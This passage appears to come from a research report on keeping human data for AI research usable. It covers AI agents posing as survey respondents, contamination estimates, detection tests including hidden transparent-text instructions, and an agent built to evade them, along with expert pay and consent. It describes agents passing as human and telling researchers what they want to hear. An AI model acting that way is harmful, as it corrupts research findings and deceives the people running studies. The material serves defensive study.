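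Agents that guess the hypothesis harm an experiment more than agents that answer carelessly. Suppose 20% of the answers come from agents that ignore the treatment. A true effect of 0.2 standard deviations shrinks to 0.16, but the study can make up for this by recruiting about 625 people per group instead of 400. Now suppose the treatment has no effect on people, but 10% of the answers come from agents that show an effect of one standard deviation because they guess that the researchers want one. The study will find an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations, and a larger sample will only make that false result look more certain.

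Westwood showed that such agents are possible but did not show how common they are. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) give the most careful estimate in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave the same survey to AI agents, to 211 people tested in person, and to respondents on seven platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports on another large study, which the survey platform Prolific funded.

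| Study | What counted as a sign of AI | Mechanical Turk | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Apparent AI help with a written answer | 84% | 8% (Prolific) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing any of five tests | 41% | 6–20% (six platforms) |
| Study funded by Prolific, as told by Retraction Watch | Text that a person probably did not write | 16% | Under 1% (12 companies) |

The figures differ partly because the studies looked for different things. A person who asks a chatbot to polish one answer counts in the first row but may not count in the others. The tests in the second row also flag some genuine people: 2.4% of those tested in person failed. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, the share of agents on Prolific, which had the lowest failure rate, was

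(6.0 − 2.4) / (100 − 2.4) ≈ 3.7%

and on Mechanical Turk it was about 40%. Prolific's failure rate was not significantly different from that of the people tested in person. Even these estimates may be too high, since people at home may paste text or look up answers.

Westwood declined an invitation to work on the Prolific study. He told Retraction Watch that the company had a financial stake in the result and that outsiders could not verify it because they had no access to Prolific's detector. His objection is reasonable, but Zhang and colleagues independently found that Prolific was the cleanest of their seven platforms. Mechanical Turk ranked worst in all three studies, and it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

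Contamination on this scale can change a study's conclusions. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed suspicious responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. A developer who used the raw data to learn what the public thinks of AI would have counted some AI-generated answers as public opinion.

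Some of the worst data come from people. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher named Litman found online groups that share tips on getting into paid surveys and trade Mechanical Turk worker accounts. Many apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English. Surveys with an open link are especially vulnerable to bad data. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey promoted partly through social media and expected to attract about 60 responses. It had 32 after three weeks and 2,334 a week later. The researchers suspected that most of these were AI-generated.

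Paying for experts doesn't remove the problem. Mercor, a start-up that recruits professionals to produce training data for AI companies, requires its contractors to install time-tracking software. According to a spokeswoman cited in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, the company had caught some of them using AI to critique the AI. A customer who receives such work pays human rates for AI feedback and may then use it as the standard for checking other AI feedback.

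### Which defences work?

Ordinary attention checks no longer help much, because agents pass them. Zhang and colleagues tried 12 tests and found five that separated agents from people. The best one checked typing for signs such as an unusually even rhythm or too few keystrokes for the length of the answer. Another tested for knowledge that a language model has and almost no person does. Two others hid instructions in transparent text, which software can read but people can't see. The remaining tests either missed nearly all the agents or wrongly flagged more than 16% of people. The researchers could detect those false flags only because they had an in-person group.

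The five tests caught every commercial agent that worked from simple instructions. They also caught six agents that outside experts, who had not seen the survey, had built to avoid detection. A seventh agent's designer knew the tests and could practise on them, and the four tests that agent faced never caught it. However, it cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1.

In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out that this protection is purely economic and that agents are getting cheaper. If the cost halved every six months, it would fall below $1 in about 16 months. They add that cheats can learn what to avoid from every published set of tests. Researchers can vary their tests and keep some secret, although that makes studies harder to repeat.

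Tests that involve video may keep working a little longer. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific participants and 17% of AI agents passed a video attention check. Asking people not to use AI may also help. Xu and Malkin suspected AI use in none of the 50 Prolific participants they asked to avoid it and in four of the 50 they didn't ask, but a difference of four people could easily be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the answers worse.

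The surest defence is to watch people answer, in a laboratory or on a video call. This is practical for a few dozen debate judges or expert reviewers, but much less so for a survey of 15,000 people in five countries. It may also bias the sample. Tchernichovski and Jacoby note that the people most likely to refuse biometric checks, such as undocumented workers and political minorities, are among those online research was most useful for reaching.

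### Are older data harder to replace?

Researchers already depend on data from before chatbots. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), a follow-up to the Mechanical Turk study, estimated how many Prolific workers were using language models to write summaries. Its detector was trained on summaries that workers had written before such models were widely available, because those were certain to be human. Researchers could not be as sure of new summaries from the same kind of website.

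But contamination alone only makes human data more expensive. Anyone who needs human-written summaries can still invite people into a room without their phones. Nobody can go back, though, to collect the behaviour of people who have never used a chatbot, or the public's first reactions to one. If spillover is as important as Rilla and colleagues suspect, this loss is significant and grows with each year of waiting.

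Older data isn't necessarily good either, since fraud and scripted bots were a problem on survey sites long before language models. Old public datasets are useful for studying how people used to answer, but they are less useful for alignment research because models have probably been trained on them. A model that reproduces their labels may have memorized them.

### What do experts cost, and how long does their work last?

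Expert answers are the most expensive kind, and most public information about their price comes from companies that sell them:

| Work | Hourly pay in 2026 | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI trainers in general, average | $31 | Mercor's compilation of salary websites |
| Lawyers | $60–150 | Mercor's advertisements |
| Doctors | $110–250 | Mercor's advertisements |
| All Mercor experts, average | $111 | Mercor |
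| Law, medicine and finance, typical rate by platform | $24–300 | A commercial job board, 4 December |
| Civil rights attorneys | Up to $400 | Recruiters' advertisements |

The Mercor figures come from Dagens PS's Swedish report *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. The range across platforms comes from AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, and the rate for attorneys comes from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Advertised rates can be well above actual earnings. Dagens PS mentions data labellers who were promised €26 an hour or more and reported pay as low as €3.

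Getting enough of experts' time can be slow even when there is money to pay them. Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day (The Star, *The work of helping AI destroy work*, 2026). That is about $133 each, or a little over an hour's work a day at the company's average rate. If these figures are right, most of these experts have little time to offer, so a project that needs hundreds of hours from a few specialists will take weeks. Mercor's chief executive also says demand is three to four times what the company can supply, though he has an interest in saying so.

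Some of what experts produce goes out of date almost at once. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for the data company Surge AI, writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years. Dagens PS reports that he then gives them to the latest version of ChatGPT and sees the answer half an hour later. Such a problem can no longer show which of two strong models is better, but it may still be useful for testing people, for example by giving reviewers a flawed solution and seeing whether they notice the error.

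Models score low on the TASTE benchmark, which suggests that they will take longer to match experts' opinions about which research is worth doing. With a fixed budget for experts, it therefore seems wiser to pay for these opinions and the reasons behind them than for another set of questions that are hard for this year's models.

### What to collect early, and how to keep it usable

The table compares the main kinds of data. The lead times are rough estimates and include preparation.

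| Kind of data | Can a model supply it? | How it ages | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of one model's outputs | Often, if people check a sample | Within months, when the model changes | Days to weeks |
| Answers that a program can check | Mostly | Answers stay correct but become too easy | Days to weeks |
| Experts' judgments of research | Not reliably so far | Over a few years, as the field changes | Weeks to months |
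| Preferences and attitudes to AI | It can only predict them | Quickly as current opinion, never as a record | Weeks |
| Tests of people overseeing AI | It can only predict them | Error rates quickly, underlying biases slowly | Weeks to months |
| Repeated measurements of the same people | It can only predict them | Slowly | At least the interval between measurements |

The first two kinds of data can mostly wait until someone needs them. For the others, a small first round of collection now is usually worth the money, either because it starts a series that later researchers can continue or because researchers may learn that they need the data too late to collect it in time.

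How much later researchers can do with the data depends on what the first team records. Xu and Malkin had hoped to repeat an earlier survey and compare the results, but struggled to find a suitable one. Some papers left out part of the questionnaire, and many did not report results for individual questions. They wrote a new survey instead, so they had no earlier answers to compare with theirs. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, recommends publishing the materials, including screenshots of what participants saw. For studies of AI, researchers should also keep the exact outputs they showed participants and record the model version.

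Each person's labels should stay separate so that a later team can calculate the agreement ceiling or check whether young and old people disagreed. Confidence ratings take a few seconds to collect and let researchers test rules for deciding whose answer to trust. Written reasons take longer but can show whether two people disagreed about the facts or about what matters. If participants get AI help, at least some should answer without it first.

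Before anyone analyses the data, the team can set aside a random part as a sealed test and keep it off the internet, where future models might train on it. A sealed set of 200 yes-or-no labels would measure a judge's accuracy to within about seven percentage points. The team should log every use of the set and might divide it into portions and open them one at a time.

This only helps if the participants agreed to later uses. Shi and colleagues' study lacked an explicit consent procedure, which is not unusual. McKee examined papers from two large AI conferences between 2021 and 2023, and of the roughly 800 that involved participants, only about a fifth reported obtaining consent and about a quarter reported an independent ethical review. A consent form can ask separately about sharing anonymised answers, testing future models and training them. It should also explain when people can no longer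 withdraw their data. Some people will refuse to help train AI, and separate questions let them take part in the study anyway, so that a survey of attitudes to AI doesn't lose the people who object to it most.
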